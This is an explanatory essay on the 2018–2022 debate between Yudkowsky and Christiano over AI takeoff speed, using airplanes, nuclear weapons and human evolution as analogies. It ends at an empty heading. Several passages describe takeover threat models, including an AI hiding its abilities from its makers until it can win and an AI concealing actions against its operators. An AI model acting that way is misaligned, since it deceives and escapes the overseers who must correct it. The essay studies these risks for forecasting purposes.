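# How the Airplane, the Atomic Bomb and Human Evolution Were Used in the 2018–2022 Debate over AI Takeoff Speed

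## What the takeoff debate was about and who took part

In writing about artificial intelligence, *takeoff* means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or from a modest effect on the world to an overwhelming one. These two changes need not happen at the same time. The LessWrong essay *Limiting factors to predict AI take off speed* opens with a definition of the first, which starts with a general AI at about human level and ends with one "capable enough to control the fate of civilization". Economists and forecasters more often mean the second, because effects on the world show up in statistics.

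Between 2018 and 2022, a small group of writers argued over whether AI takeoff would happen in one abrupt jump or through a series of increasingly useful systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a jump. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who by 2021 ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), expected slightly weaker AI to come first and have almost as much effect. No takeoff had happened yet, so both argued from history: the first airplane, the atomic bomb, the evolution of the human brain, and the record of how most technologies improve.

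### Why the speed matters

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander explained why takeoff speed matters in practice. In a gradual takeoff, people see that something drastic is happening before it becomes dangerous. They can test AIs slightly less capable than humans, observe how those AIs respond, and involve governments. In a sudden takeoff, the conventional view may still be that transformative AI is thirty years away on the day it arrives. Researchers would then need to have worked out in advance, without trial and error on weaker systems, the methods for making an AI pursue what its makers intend, known as alignment theory.

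The speed of takeoff also affects how many actors would have a say in what happens. In a sudden takeoff, whoever builds the first system controls what happens next, whereas in a gradual one governments and large firms compete over the outcome as usual. AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence about the future of AI, argued in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) that a sharp jump in progress makes it likelier that one party gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human mental work.) A jump also makes it likelier that a single deployment decides the outcome. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, wrote in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018) that a small group or an AI system could take over the world without a sudden jump in anything,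 though she thought this less likely.

Alexander concluded that people who expect a slow takeoff should worry less about getting every technical detail right beforehand and more about steering governments and companies. So the argument about airplanes and bombs affected what people concerned about AI did with their careers and money.

*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well overall, but not unambiguously, because AI would already have upended economies and societies before the most dangerous systems appeared. A "slow" takeoff may also not be slow in the ordinary sense. In a later post, *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compared the gradual case to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but which nobody would want to ski down. The researcher Tom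 Davidson, whose model he was describing, estimated that about three years would pass between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

### What both men expected, and where they parted

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Christiano sketched this loop in a chat with Yudkowsky on 14 September 2021 (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). At some point, he said, AI would double the speed of the whole field of AI research. The next doubling might take another six months, the one after that three months, and so on.

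Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky about the state of the world when rapid AI self-improvement begins. He expected AI to overtake human researchers at about the point where it improves things as fast as they do, which gives a first doubling time of around a year. Yudkowsky's picture allowed for weeks or less. Christiano reasoned that if a prototype could explode in a day, an earlier system could have exploded in a month, and would have done so first. Yudkowsky did not accept that the earlier system had to exist in any useful form. He thought AI could go from improvements that peter out to improvements that compound within a very short time, with few visible results beforehand.

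Christiano therefore framed the dispute around what comes before superintelligence, and claimed that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world sooner. Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous, because people who believe in slow takeoff usually expect the big effects to come more years after 2021 than he did. Their effects come "sooner" only relative to the arrival of superintelligence. His complaint is fair about calendar dates, but it doesn't refute Christiano's point, which was about the order of events.

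### Christiano's test

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) proposed a test for slow takeoff based on world output, the total value of everything the world economy produces. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expected the same pattern at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

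By Alexander's figure, world output now doubles about every 25 years, which is a little under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% growth a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Even a "slow" takeoff in this sense therefore involves growth far faster than any on record for the world economy. The takeoff is not slow if output grows 3% a year and then doubles within a year, without first doubling over four years. Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

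Yudkowsky was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the latter. But he thought the test did not capture what he feared. Christiano had described the fast view as growth jumping from 3% to 3,000% a year without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky replied that his main expectation was that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", which would leave no period of 3,000% growth to measure.

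He argued that world output tends to return to its trend after a disturbance because regulation and slow adoption limit it more than invention does. Scientists can already design a vaccine in about a day, for example, and the rest of the time goes on approval, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes very little. He expected that companies would be able to build true self-driving cars before the end but would still be waiting for permission to sell them. Alexander adds another argument for the same side. An AI that means to act against its makers has reason to hide its abilities until it is strong enough to win, and growth would look ordinary while it was hiding them.

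If Yudkowsky is right about this, AI could improve quite smoothly in the laboratory and the output test would still come out "fast", because the test measures both the technology and society's willingness to adopt it. Christiano saw this difficulty and said his main update from the conversation was that Yudkowsky did not predict anyone coming out of nowhere with a model that earns a great deal of money, only with one that could end the world. He answered that at least some countries would let people build factories, robots, solar panels and power lines, and that the whole world was unlikely to refuse. He also objected that it is very hard to check a theory in which nothing unusual happens until the last day. When they considered a bet on whether world output would grow 10% in some year before the catastrophe, he pointed out to Yudkowsky that "you don't get to win until doom".

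They later agreed on one question that could be answered in the near term, about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. For most of the other questions, they had to rely on historical evidence.

### How the debate unfolded, 2008–2022

The debate was ten years old when Christiano took it up. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a long series of blog posts. Hanson expected AI to arrive the way the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions did, through many inventions over decades or longer, each building on the last, with no single moment of change. Yudkowsky thought the transition to superintelligence might take anywhere from a few hours to a few years. Their exchange made "foom" the nickname for a fast takeoff. They later collected the posts in a book, along with guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman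 and a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate. Hanson expected the first human-like AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers. Machine learning then advanced much faster than brain copying, which Alexander thought made Hanson's position less relevant and left Christiano as the chief gradualist.

The book also reprints a technical report, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", which Yudkowsky announced on 29 April 2013 (the date given on the LessWrong index page *AI Takeoff*). "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" tried to move from comparisons to quantities by asking how much further ability a given amount of thinking produces, and whether that return holds up when the thinker works on improving itself. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Yudkowsky disputed the futurist Ray Kurzweil's expectation that computer chips would go on improving at their usual pace even after superintelligence.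 He imagined minds running a million times as fast as ours, which would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds and live through the equivalent of the time from Socrates to Turing in about 21 hours. He asked whether such minds would still need a year and a half to design the next generation of chips. He argued that a historical trend reflects the amount of thought that went into it, and that AI would change that amount.

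Two reviews of the arguments appeared in February 2018. AI Impacts published its page on the 23rd, and Christiano posted *Takeoff speeds* on his blog on the 24th. Grace announced the AI Impacts page that same day and remarked that Christiano "had basically the same idea at the same time". She had found the existing debate disappointing because hardly anyone changed anyone else's mind. Her page goes through eleven proposed reasons to expect a *discontinuity* near AGI, meaning a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts found none of them strong enough to raise the chance much above the very low rate for technologies in general, but called the question open. Grace thought she was probably missing something, because many people who had thought about the matter disagreed with her.

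That low general rate needed supporting data, which Katja Grace's project was meant to supply. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), she described it as a study of when technologies have made big jumps, in what kinds of situations, and how often. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) had presented the main results in April 2020, covering 37 technological trends. She and her colleagues found ten events, including nuclear weapons, that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its earlier course, and five more that put one ten to a hundred years ahead.

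The two camps held long discussions in September 2021, in channels that MIRI set up on the chat service Discord. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI by the time the logs came out, talked with Yudkowsky first, and Nate Soares of MIRI moderated. Christiano joined later, as did Ajeya Cotra (of the foundation Open Philanthropy), Rohin Shah (of the AI company DeepMind), Shulman (then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute) and several others. MIRI deliberately published the transcripts largely unedited, so they contain misunderstandings and bad temper that a paper would have left out. The first appeared in late 2021, and the audio edition, *2021 MIRI Conversations*, dates two of the later ones to 23 and 28 February 2022. Alexander's summary followed in 2022 and brought the argument to many more readers.

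### A request for examples and an answer

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano had considered the idea of a missing piece, often called "secret sauce" in the debate, a single component that takes a system from doing almost nothing to working. He thought such cases were uncommon in history and saw no reason to expect AGI to be one of them. He wrote that, to the extent that people on the other side based their views on historical examples, he would love to have some "canonical examples" from them so that everyone could discuss something concrete.

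Yudkowsky answered three and a half years later, in the live commentary he typed on the essay before his September chat with Christiano. Yudkowsky and Christiano reproduce his answer as a string of exasperated questions. He asked about humans and chimps, fission weapons, and the Wright brothers, with their attention to stability and their wind tunnel. He also asked about two DeepMind programs: AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AlphaFold 2, whose predictions of protein shapes startled specialists even after its predecessor had surprised them. Christiano had also claimed that AI applications owed relatively little to key insights, and Yudkowsky replied by citing the transformer, the neural network design behind language models such as GPT-3.

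The items on this list are of different kinds. Yudkowsky himself said that AlphaFold 2 combined many pieces with precedents scattered around the field, and that other groups lacked DeepMind's skill at putting them together, so it was hardly a single component. For the Wright brothers, he named a way of working. Christiano had already discussed two of the other entries in 2018, when he described nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his historical pattern and the comparison of humans with chimps as the best argument against him. Yudkowsky listed humans and chimps twice, the second time because, he said, the case shows what kinds of minds it is possible to build.

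## The case that one missing piece can cause a jump

For years, people who expected an abrupt takeoff published no detailed reply to Christiano's essay. In the LessWrong thread *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote that he and his colleagues still disagreed with it and still thought the issue mattered, but they had other work to do and their view had many parts to explain. Yudkowsky explained many of those parts in his September 2021 commentary.

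Yudkowsky disputed Christiano's claim that a slightly weaker AI would come first and have almost as much effect on both military power and growth. He was willing to grant that the weaker AI would exist, at least in some sense, but denied that its effects would be almost as large.

### From insights to ability, and from ability to effect

Yudkowsky said that if a very powerful AI depends on twenty critical insights, an earlier system with nineteen of them does not necessarily have about 95% of its intelligence. His example was AlphaGo. Nearly everything in it was standard by 2016, including the matrix arithmetic, the usual building blocks of neural networks and Google's own chips, but it still broke the trend in how well computers played Go. A graph of playing strength would show a jump even though a graph of the ingredients would look smooth.

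Even an AI that did have 95% of the ability might not have 95% of the effect, because some abilities matter only when they are complete. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that wants to act against its operators and can hide 95% of what it does. This AI would do nothing, because it would get caught, while a slightly more skilled AI that could hide everything would act.

He also gave the example of a self-driving car that can handle 99% of road situations. He said it is worth almost nothing because nobody can let it drive alone, but that it would be valuable in a new city with fenced roads and no human drivers, if anyone were allowed to build one. So the gap between what a machine can do and the effect it has depends on its surroundings as well as on the machine. The example is weaker than it looks, though, because people tend to find smaller uses for a technology that falls short of its main purpose.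 Carmakers, for instance, have sold lane-keeping and adaptive cruise control for years.

Yudkowsky added self-improvement to these two gaps. He thought a tiny change in the machine could turn progress that dies out into progress that compounds, and he compared this to the difference between neutron multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 in a nuclear reactor.

Yudkowsky said he was only exhibiting possible histories in which a precursor has 95% of the code but nothing like 95% of the impact, and he asked readers not to treat any one of them as the basis for his view. If he is right, smooth progress in the inputs doesn't guarantee smooth effects, but this doesn't show that a jump is likely. He thought the point mattered anyway because, as he read it, Christiano's essay never argued for smoothness, but took it as the default and found possible flaws in each argument against it. He said one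 could as easily write the opposite essay, taking fast takeoff as the default and finding flaws in every argument for slow takeoff.

### Ten components

A small calculation shows when a missing piece produces a jump. In a system with ten components, each could be scored from zero (absent) to 100% (as good as it will ever be). Output could then be the sum of the components' contributions, each worth up to a tenth of the maximum output, or the product of all ten scores.

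| State of the ten components | Output if they add | Output if they multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Nine complete, one absent | 90% | 0% |
| Nine complete, one at 10% | 91% | 10% |
| Nine complete, one at 50% | 95% | 50% |
| All ten at 90% | 90% | 35% |
| All ten at 50% | 50% | 0.1% |

Hanson describes inventions that build on one another, such as the gears, steam engine and railroad in Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. This is close to the adding column, because each invention is useful before the next one arrives. The missing-piece argument depends on the multiplying column, where nine finished components are worth nothing without the tenth.

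Multiplying the components together doesn't by itself produce a jump. If the tenth component improves from 10% to 20% to 40% over several years, output also doubles each time, and observers can see it coming. A jump also requires the tenth component to go from almost nothing to almost complete in a short time, while the other nine are already in good condition. Writers on AI call such a situation an *overhang*, meaning unused potential that one further change could release at once. The bottom rows of the table describe a different case, in which every component exists early in a poor version and all of them improve together. Going from 90% to 100% on every component nearly triples the output, which is a steep rise, but the system never goes suddenly from barely working to working well.

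Yudkowsky's sketch of general intelligence follows the pattern in the table's top row. He listed perception with some control over imagination, a library of concepts, memory for events and memory for skills, and said that chimpanzees have all of these and that adding reflection produces a human. Once an AI worked, he said, its builders could make its brain 100 times larger by buying 100 times as many chips, and run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast. He expected that AGI still needed at least one more big insight, perhaps two to four, and did not think that making existing networks larger would be enough.

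Nate Soares thought this was the real disagreement between the two sides. In his account, Christiano believed that the fundamental insights had already been found and only painstaking scaling remained, while Yudkowsky believed that large insights were still missing and that things would go quickly once somebody found them. In the terms of the table, they disagreed about whether any component was still at zero in 2021.

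Machine learning has components of this kind. Yudkowsky mentioned batch normalization, a technique that keeps the signals inside a neural network at a steady scale during training, and imagined an AI system that starts working only after somebody tells its builders about the technique. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but denied that it happens to the best system in the field, because the leading teams have already made the easy improvements. A missing piece can therefore make the whole field jump only if every team lacks it.

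### The engine that does not move

One reader of the published logs compared Yudkowsky's idea of AGI to a steam locomotive with an important part missing. People can push the locomotive at perhaps 1 km/h, but once they put in the missing part, it accelerates to 100 km/h. In this analogy, Christiano keeps asking when the locomotive will travel at a steady 20 km/h. It never will, because people can't push it that fast, and under its own power it passes 20 on the way to 100. On this view, an AGI with 95% of its parts would have very little of the complete system's ability.

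The comparison illustrates the argument well, but other readers saw a problem with it. It describes removing a part from a finished engine, which is not how inventors work. Thomas Savery and Thomas Newcomen built steam engines long before James Watt improved on them. Their engines lacked important ideas, including Watt's separate condenser, so they were slow and wasted most of their fuel, but they still did useful work pumping water. Efficiency had to improve for many years before an engine could move even its own weight, let alone a train.

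Someone then replied on Yudkowsky's behalf that this history settles less than it seems to. They granted that the first AGI will no doubt be pathetic compared with later ones, as the first atomic bombs were, but argued that its impact on the world depends on how intelligence works, and that no law of nature gives all prototypes about the same impact. This is a fair reply, but it abandons the claim that nothing works until the last part is in. The new claim is that even a poor first version may be powerful enough to matter, which is a claim about intelligence that engines provide no evidence for.

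### Amazon, Bitcoin and Steve Jobs

Yudkowsky also asked for examples from business. He thought that if Christiano were right, some older firm with nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas should be worth about a tenth as much as Amazon today, and he asked where it was. An inventor using the name Satoshi Nakamoto released the digital currency Bitcoin in 2009. Yudkowsky asked which earlier paper had all but one of Nakamoto's ideas and produced a currency a year before Bitcoin with a tenth of its transactions.

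Amazon and Bitcoin are decent examples of his narrow point that a rival can have most of the ingredients and almost none of the success. But Amazon's lead over its rivals is a gap between companies at one time, and Christiano's thesis was about change over time. Amazon started as an online bookshop and took more than two decades to become what it is. Bitcoin began with a handful of enthusiasts and was worth almost nothing for its first year. Neither changed the world suddenly when the last idea was added. Yudkowsky would have said that a sufficiently capable AI differs because it would not wait for customers or official approval. He may be right, but then the speed comes from what the AI can do by itself, and Amazon and Bitcoin are no guide to that.

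Two weeks later, Yudkowsky said that Steve Jobs had looked for a successor at Apple who was 90% as good as he was, and had not found one despite having almost unlimited money to offer. Yudkowsky suggested that remarkable people have few near equals because becoming one requires passing many all-or-nothing thresholds at the same time, as in the multiplying column. He expected AI projects to have even fewer near equals, since there would be far fewer projects than there are humans.

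When Richard Ngo asked for a source on Jobs's search, Yudkowsky said it was his memory of a recent conversation. Carl Shulman accepted the pattern but thought ordinary statistics explained it. Few people are near the top on several traits at once, and large markets turn small differences in ability into large differences in income. He said the same kind of data suggests that the leader in a new technology is usually months to a few years ahead. That lead is real but much smaller than Yudkowsky's argument needed. Christiano thought the question was irrelevant to AI, because he was extrapolating how technologies improve on measures people care about and had made no claim about how alike people are.

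### Every jump looks continuous afterwards

Yudkowsky predicted that, whatever happens, someone will be able to look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed AGI. An hour before Chicago had a critical nuclear pile, he said, it had one that was almost critical. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower. He argued that some step in any process is continuous, but that the real world "is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways."

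He gave the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. They could have happened without anyone flying a small plane into a building and killing 100 people the year before. Even if someone had, the world would not have reacted with a scaled-down version of its response to the larger attacks. Similarly, a slightly worse AI system may exist without exciting a board of directors into spending $100 million on making it bigger.

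Yudkowsky is right that finding a precursor afterwards proves very little, but finding a jump afterwards is about as easy. AlphaGo is continuous with earlier work if one counts its ingredients and a break if one counts wins at Go, so each side can choose the measure that supports its view. Christiano tried to resolve this by specifying which kind of precursor he meant. He said he had no strong view about whether an earlier system would contain 90% of the technology, but claimed that whatever the dangerous system does, earlier systems could do practically the same thing. The argument about having nineteen insights out of twenty therefore doesn't address his position. The argument about effects still does, because an AI that hides perfectly achieves something that an AI hiding almost perfectly never does.

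### Secrets

If a jump needs one component to go from nothing to nearly complete, somebody must also find that component before everyone else does. Yudkowsky borrowed an idea from the investor Peter Thiel, who uses *secrets* to mean important things that people could know but few do. Yudkowsky argued that Christiano's essay describes a world without secrets, where everyone knows which line of research leads to AGI and how profitable it will be, and several rich organizations are already paying for it. In that world, nobody can spend $1 billion on the key idea before somebody else has spent $100 million on it.

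Yudkowsky thought technology seldom works like that. The Wright Flyer accounted for a small part of all spending on transportation, and the first reactor and bomb for a small part of military research. When DeepMind was building AlphaGo, companies were putting billions into better software, but he knew of no other team of about fifteen people attempting the same thing with a large company's computers. More generally, he claimed that advances often come in areas where too little is invested for two groups to be working on the same thing.

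Christiano replied that it generally takes a lot of work to make something valuable, and that more people are already doing that work where the rewards are larger. He thought a small group might well overtake a field of hobbyists, but would find it much harder to overtake a field with billions of dollars in it, and he expected AI to be such a field long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky agreed that most things take a lot of work, but said that this alone doesn't separate the two views. He argued that ruling out a secret also requires assuming that the project costs something like $100 billion, that several parties will invest $10 billion first, and that $10 billion buys much of the benefit because there are no large thresholds on the way.

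The evidence was mixed. As Christiano read the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the new model matched the earlier state of the art with roughly a hundredth of the computing in English–German translation and about a tenth in English–French. He had not expected a gain that large from a small group and counted it as evidence against his view, though he thought it was smaller than earlier breakthroughs and expected later ones to be smaller still. On the other side, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, pointed to Thiel's own investments in many startups that build physical things and had grand stories about what they would do. As far as Karnofsky could tell, none had come close to living up to those stories, though some had made money in more modest ways.

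Yudkowsky accepted that AGI might come by a route investors already knew well, as in chipmaking, where thousands of small improvements add up year after year. But he objected to Christiano's taking this for granted, and pointed out that even in chipmaking one firm, TSMC of Taiwan, was ahead of everyone else.

### What each example was for

A historical case can prove that jumps are possible, provide evidence of how often they occur, or provide evidence about intelligence in particular. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing these three uses.

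One good example is enough to show that a jump is possible. Yudkowsky used the almost-critical pile and the Wright brothers' prototypes this way, to refute a general rule that a nearly finished technology has nearly the full effect. Bitcoin and Amazon served the same purpose. But Christiano had never denied that jumps can happen, and he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

Yudkowsky also claimed that jumps are common, and his evidence is weakest here. When he brought up Amazon and Bitcoin, he said that history contained many such cases and that he had trouble thinking of a clear one on the other side, though the steam engine is one. At the end of the first night's chat, he said that the world was full of technologies that began as unprecedented prototypes inside large fields, and gave the airplane, the reactor and the bomb as examples. All five are famous successes that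 he picked from memory. He did not count the technologies that improved quietly, which he would need to do to know how common jumps are.

Of his examples, only the comparison between humans and chimpanzees was meant as evidence about intelligence itself. He took it to show that a modest change to a brain can bring a huge range of new abilities at once, which meant AI builders could find whatever makes this possible. He thought natural selection, humans and AGI obviously belonged in one group, but admitted that they differed too much, and the data were too scarce, for proper statistics.

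He said he did not think bridge lengths or atomic weapons had anything to do with AGI. He discussed them because Christiano and Shulman seemed to think they did, and he hoped to understand their reasoning. If so, proof that the airplane and the bomb arrived gradually would have done little to change his mind. But he did think human evolution was relevant. He told Ajeya Cotra that if our ancestors had simply grown more of the same brain and got predictably more from it, intelligence would be less frightening.

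## The case that powerful AI will have nearly as powerful precursors

Christiano based his case for a gradual takeoff on two premises. The first was that a slightly worse version of AGI would be easier to make than AGI itself, so somebody would make it first. The second was that this worse version would already bring growth almost as fast, and military power almost as great, as AGI would. Yudkowsky disputed the second premise, so Christiano had to explain why a precursor would be so valuable and why it would come early enough to matter.

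Christiano argued from investors' incentives. If a developer can raise $10 billion to train an AI capable of taking over the world, he reasoned, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that could merely transform the world, and collect six months of "absurd profits". Similarly, someone could have spent less, earlier, on a system that gave a fairly large military advantage, and then used it to seize the stronger project. A single project can therefore leap from obscurity to dominance only if everyone else has passed up the money and power available along the way.

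The premise that worse versions come first holds whether they appear an hour or five years earlier. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano wrote "before" and meant years without saying so. Christiano needs his argument about investment to show that the gap would last years.

### Why crowded fields move smoothly

In an exchange with readers of the 2021 transcripts, Christiano summarized his view in two general claims. The first is that if a goal is obviously very valuable, many people will work on it by many different routes. The second is that in fields with a lot of spending and impact, most technological progress is gradual on most measures. He added that nobody had said much about why AI should be an exception, whereas for nuclear weapons one could make "fantastic arguments" for expecting a jump.

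The supply of easy improvements connects the two claims. In a neglected field, large and easy gains remain, and one good team can make several of them at once. Once a field is crowded, earlier teams have already made those gains, and each further improvement takes more work. In a published chat with Yudkowsky, Christiano said his view predicts faster improvement in things on which people have spent little. He separately predicted that people would spend enormous sums on every technology relevant to AGI. He needed both predictions because the first alone would allow a jump if AGI turned out to be a neglected field.

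He estimated annual spending at roughly $10 billion on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected something more like trillions before a takeoff. A small team would then have to get ahead of an industry with trillions of dollars of accumulated research behind it. He didn't think DeepMind's jump in Go showed that a small team could do this, because there a large team had moved into a field where single programmers had been working.

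Christiano accepted that new ideas appear, but he thought a new approach usually starts out worse than the established one and needs work to catch up, so progress consists of two continuous curves that cross. In a small field, nobody pays attention to the new approach until the curves cross. In a big field, well before that point, people start investing a good fraction of what the older technology receives, and outsiders get plenty of data. His examples were solar power, fusion, digital computers, early automobiles and deep learning. He used history mostly here, as evidence about how money and effort shape progress, and his argument did not require any of these technologies to resemble a mind.

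AI Impacts made a related argument with an imaginary case in which today's guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second, but a gun would be a hundred times more useful if its bullets flew just over 500. Manufacturers would try to reach that speed even if the faster gun cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce. Bullet speed would then jump without a similar jump in value for money. AI Impacts suggested that nuclear weapons fit this pattern, with a jump in explosive power per unit of mass and no obvious jump in cost-effectiveness. It called the argument theoretical and did not know how well the evidence supports it.

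The gun example works only if manufacturers know where the threshold is. If nobody suspects that 500 metres per second matters, nobody spends in advance, and the first maker to reach it gets the whole hundredfold gain. This was Yudkowsky's point about secrets. The example also measures value for money, which is the right measure for a buyer but much less reassuring to someone the gun might be used against.

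One reader of the transcripts raised a different objection, that the prediction depends on how broadly one defines a field. The Wright brothers had few rivals in heavier-than-air flight, but the field looks more crowded if it includes balloons and airships. After any jump, a defender of Christiano could say that the winners had been working in a small field. Christiano answered that he would be surprised if a technology that few people worked on rapidly overtook the best existing one at a task people care a lot about, even a task as broad as making money. He agreed that this sometimes happens but thought it accounted for a minority of progress. The reader was not wholly satisfied, because a few inventions have far more impact than the rest. The Manhattan Project might look like a small jump in military technology as a whole, but it mattered enormously.

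### What a gradual rise would look like

Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful in each domain until its output was comparable to that of humans. From that point, he said, one can estimate the time to takeoff from how long AI takes to double its impact. AI that helps programmers would be poor at first, then slightly better, and would greatly speed up coding before anything drastic happened.

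He described total output as a sum, *x* + *y*, in which *x* comes from humans and *y* from AI, with *y* growing faster. Suppose, for illustration, that human output stays at 100 while AI output starts at 1 and doubles every year. Total output then grows by 1% in the first year, 4% in the third, 14% in the fifth and 39% in the seventh. It more than doubles, from 108 to 228, between the end of the third year and the end of the seventh. This four-year doubling comes before any one-year doubling, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, even though AI output rises from 1% of human output to more than 100% in seven years.

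The result in this example depends on the starting value and the steady doubling. If AI output stays near zero until some last component is in place and then doubles every week, the same calculation gives a fast takeoff. Christiano thought this unlikely, because a system that doubled more slowly would have overtaken humans first.

### The reasons people gave for a jump

Christiano's essay and the AI Impacts page each go through a list of reasons to expect a jump. The lists overlap, and the table combines them.

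| Reason to expect a jump | Discussed by | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Humans far outdid chimpanzees after a small evolutionary change | Both | Evolution was not selecting for what humans turned out to be good at; AI developers will aim for usefulness |
| Bigger brains seem to bring outsized gains, so more hardware may too | AI Impacts | If hardware is such a cheap way to improve, developers will already be using a lot of it |
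| One missing piece, or one simple algorithm, remains to be found | Both | People have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare |
| AGI may arrive as a side effect of other work | Christiano | People will see it coming and invest heavily |
| Past some threshold of generality, a system can learn anything | Christiano | Designers will give up speed or cheapness to get generality early, so the first general systems will be weak |
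| Understanding "clicks" all at once | Christiano | He did not yet understand the argument and was unsure there was anything in it |
| AI will improve itself | Both | AI that is mediocre at this will come first; feedback loops are common and seldom come to dominate |
| Powerful AI will spread quickly, since copies cost little | Both | AI that spreads at a middling speed will come in between; new copies will replace slightly worse software |
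| Whoever can afford to train the first AGI can run vast numbers of it | Both | Somebody will already have trained a slightly worse system |
| Output leaps when the last human leaves a process | Christiano | By then the humans will be adding only a little |
| The first example of a new kind of thing may start out very good | AI Impacts | On any measure that matters, people will have made progress by other means |
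| AlphaZero, one DeepMind program that mastered several games, was a jump | AI Impacts | One case among many fronts says little, and perhaps few people were working on that measure |
| An AI that matches humans at every skill will far exceed them at some | AI Impacts | People can combine partial machines with human workers, as drivers do with satellite navigation |
| Smooth technical progress can cross a threshold in value | AI Impacts | Developers will spend heavily to reach a valuable threshold, as in the gun example |
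| Slightly beating humans is worth far more than nearly matching them | AI Impacts | Humans differ in skill, and the comparison comes out differently for each task |

Three of Christiano's answers, on self-improvement, on the speed of deployment and on training, place an intermediate system between the weak one and the strong one. The strength of these answers depends on how much time passes between the systems. On self-improvement, Yudkowsky said that humans took about 10,000 years to go from mediocre at improving their mental systems to barely able to build AI, which is a very short time by the standards of evolution. He thought that, by analogy, a mediocre self-improving AI would arrive about a month before a great one.

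Readers who discussed Christiano's essay online gave a better answer. They argued that by the time an AI can reason that it runs on computer chips and should therefore design better ones, engineers will already be using slightly less general systems to improve those chips. The economy has always contained such a loop, since output pays for better technology, which raises output. On this view, self-improving AI speeds up a process that is already running, and people outside the laboratory can watch it accelerate.

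Yudkowsky found the claim about generality "very plausibly true". He thought the first general AI might well be weaker than humans, since developers will reach generality with a simpler system than a chimpanzee's brain. But he did not think this meant the system would take years to become dangerous once somebody gave it a hundred times as much computing power. It might also have abilities that early humans lacked, such as writing code or playing superhuman Go after a day of practice. He was more dismissive of the answer about the last human leaving a process, which he called a poor description of how automobiles replaced horses or how humans dropped out of top-level Go.

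Several of the AI Impacts answers rely on jumps being rare in general. AI Impacts reported about five verified cases of an advance worth more than ten years of earlier progress, from a search that was still under way. It excluded cases where a measure first rises above zero, since every measure does that once. That exclusion is reasonable for a measure such as the number of scooters of a particular brand, but it fits AGI less well, because many people expect AGI to be the first of its kind. AI Impacts treated that possibility separately, in the row about starting out very good.

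### Smoothness as the starting assumption

Yudkowsky's most general complaint was that Christiano took smoothness for granted. He suspected that the assumption came from competitive manufacturing, where many firms' small improvements make a product 10% better each year, and that Christiano never defended the comparison. He asked Christiano to describe concretely what kind of AI would be general enough to double the world economy over four years but not general enough to improve itself or end the world, and to explain why nobody would build something deeper in the meantime.

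Christiano could answer that no single system has to stay in that window, because a series of improving systems could together produce the doubling. Yudkowsky would say that one of those systems will cross a threshold long before the four years are up, which returns them to their disagreement about thresholds.

The complaint applies less to AI Impacts, which tried to justify its starting assumption by counting past jumps. Gloor (2019), in *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?*, called both pieces forceful and well received, and wrote that the longer they went unanswered, the less weight he gave to the possibility that proponents of a fast takeoff were right.

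Yudkowsky also argued that useful precursors could exist without having much visible effect. Flawless machine translation, for example, would leave most barriers to trade and cross-border hiring in place, because most of them are not about language. He expected the decisive system to be a research prototype far ahead of anything on sale. Its builders might also keep quiet about an earlier version that was impressive enough to attract unwelcome attention but not strong enough to achieve what they wanted. Christiano conceded part of this, saying that a hard takeoff was very likely if people, for reasons unrelated to what AI could do, refused or were unable to use it to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing.

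Christiano also asked what else Yudkowsky's view predicts. If large, unforeseen advances are normal, they should also appear in fusion reactors, rockets, solar panels and semiconductors, and he thought they accounted for little of the progress there. He took the view to imply that AI systems would go quickly from much worse than humans to much better, whereas he expected them to move slowly through the human range on many tasks. Regulation doesn't easily explain slow progress on tasks such as games and tests, since a program needs no licence to attempt them.

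Yudkowsky did not accept that he had to provide such a list. His more confident claims were about AI well beyond human level, and he compared the period before that to atmospheric turbulence. He still maintained that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 had surprised people who believed in smooth progress. Christiano answered that nobody can say this without having made some kind of prediction. If Yudkowsky holds that only general intelligence develops in jumps, he does not need to show jumps in solar panels, but airplanes and reactors are then weak evidence about AI.

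### How confident Christiano was

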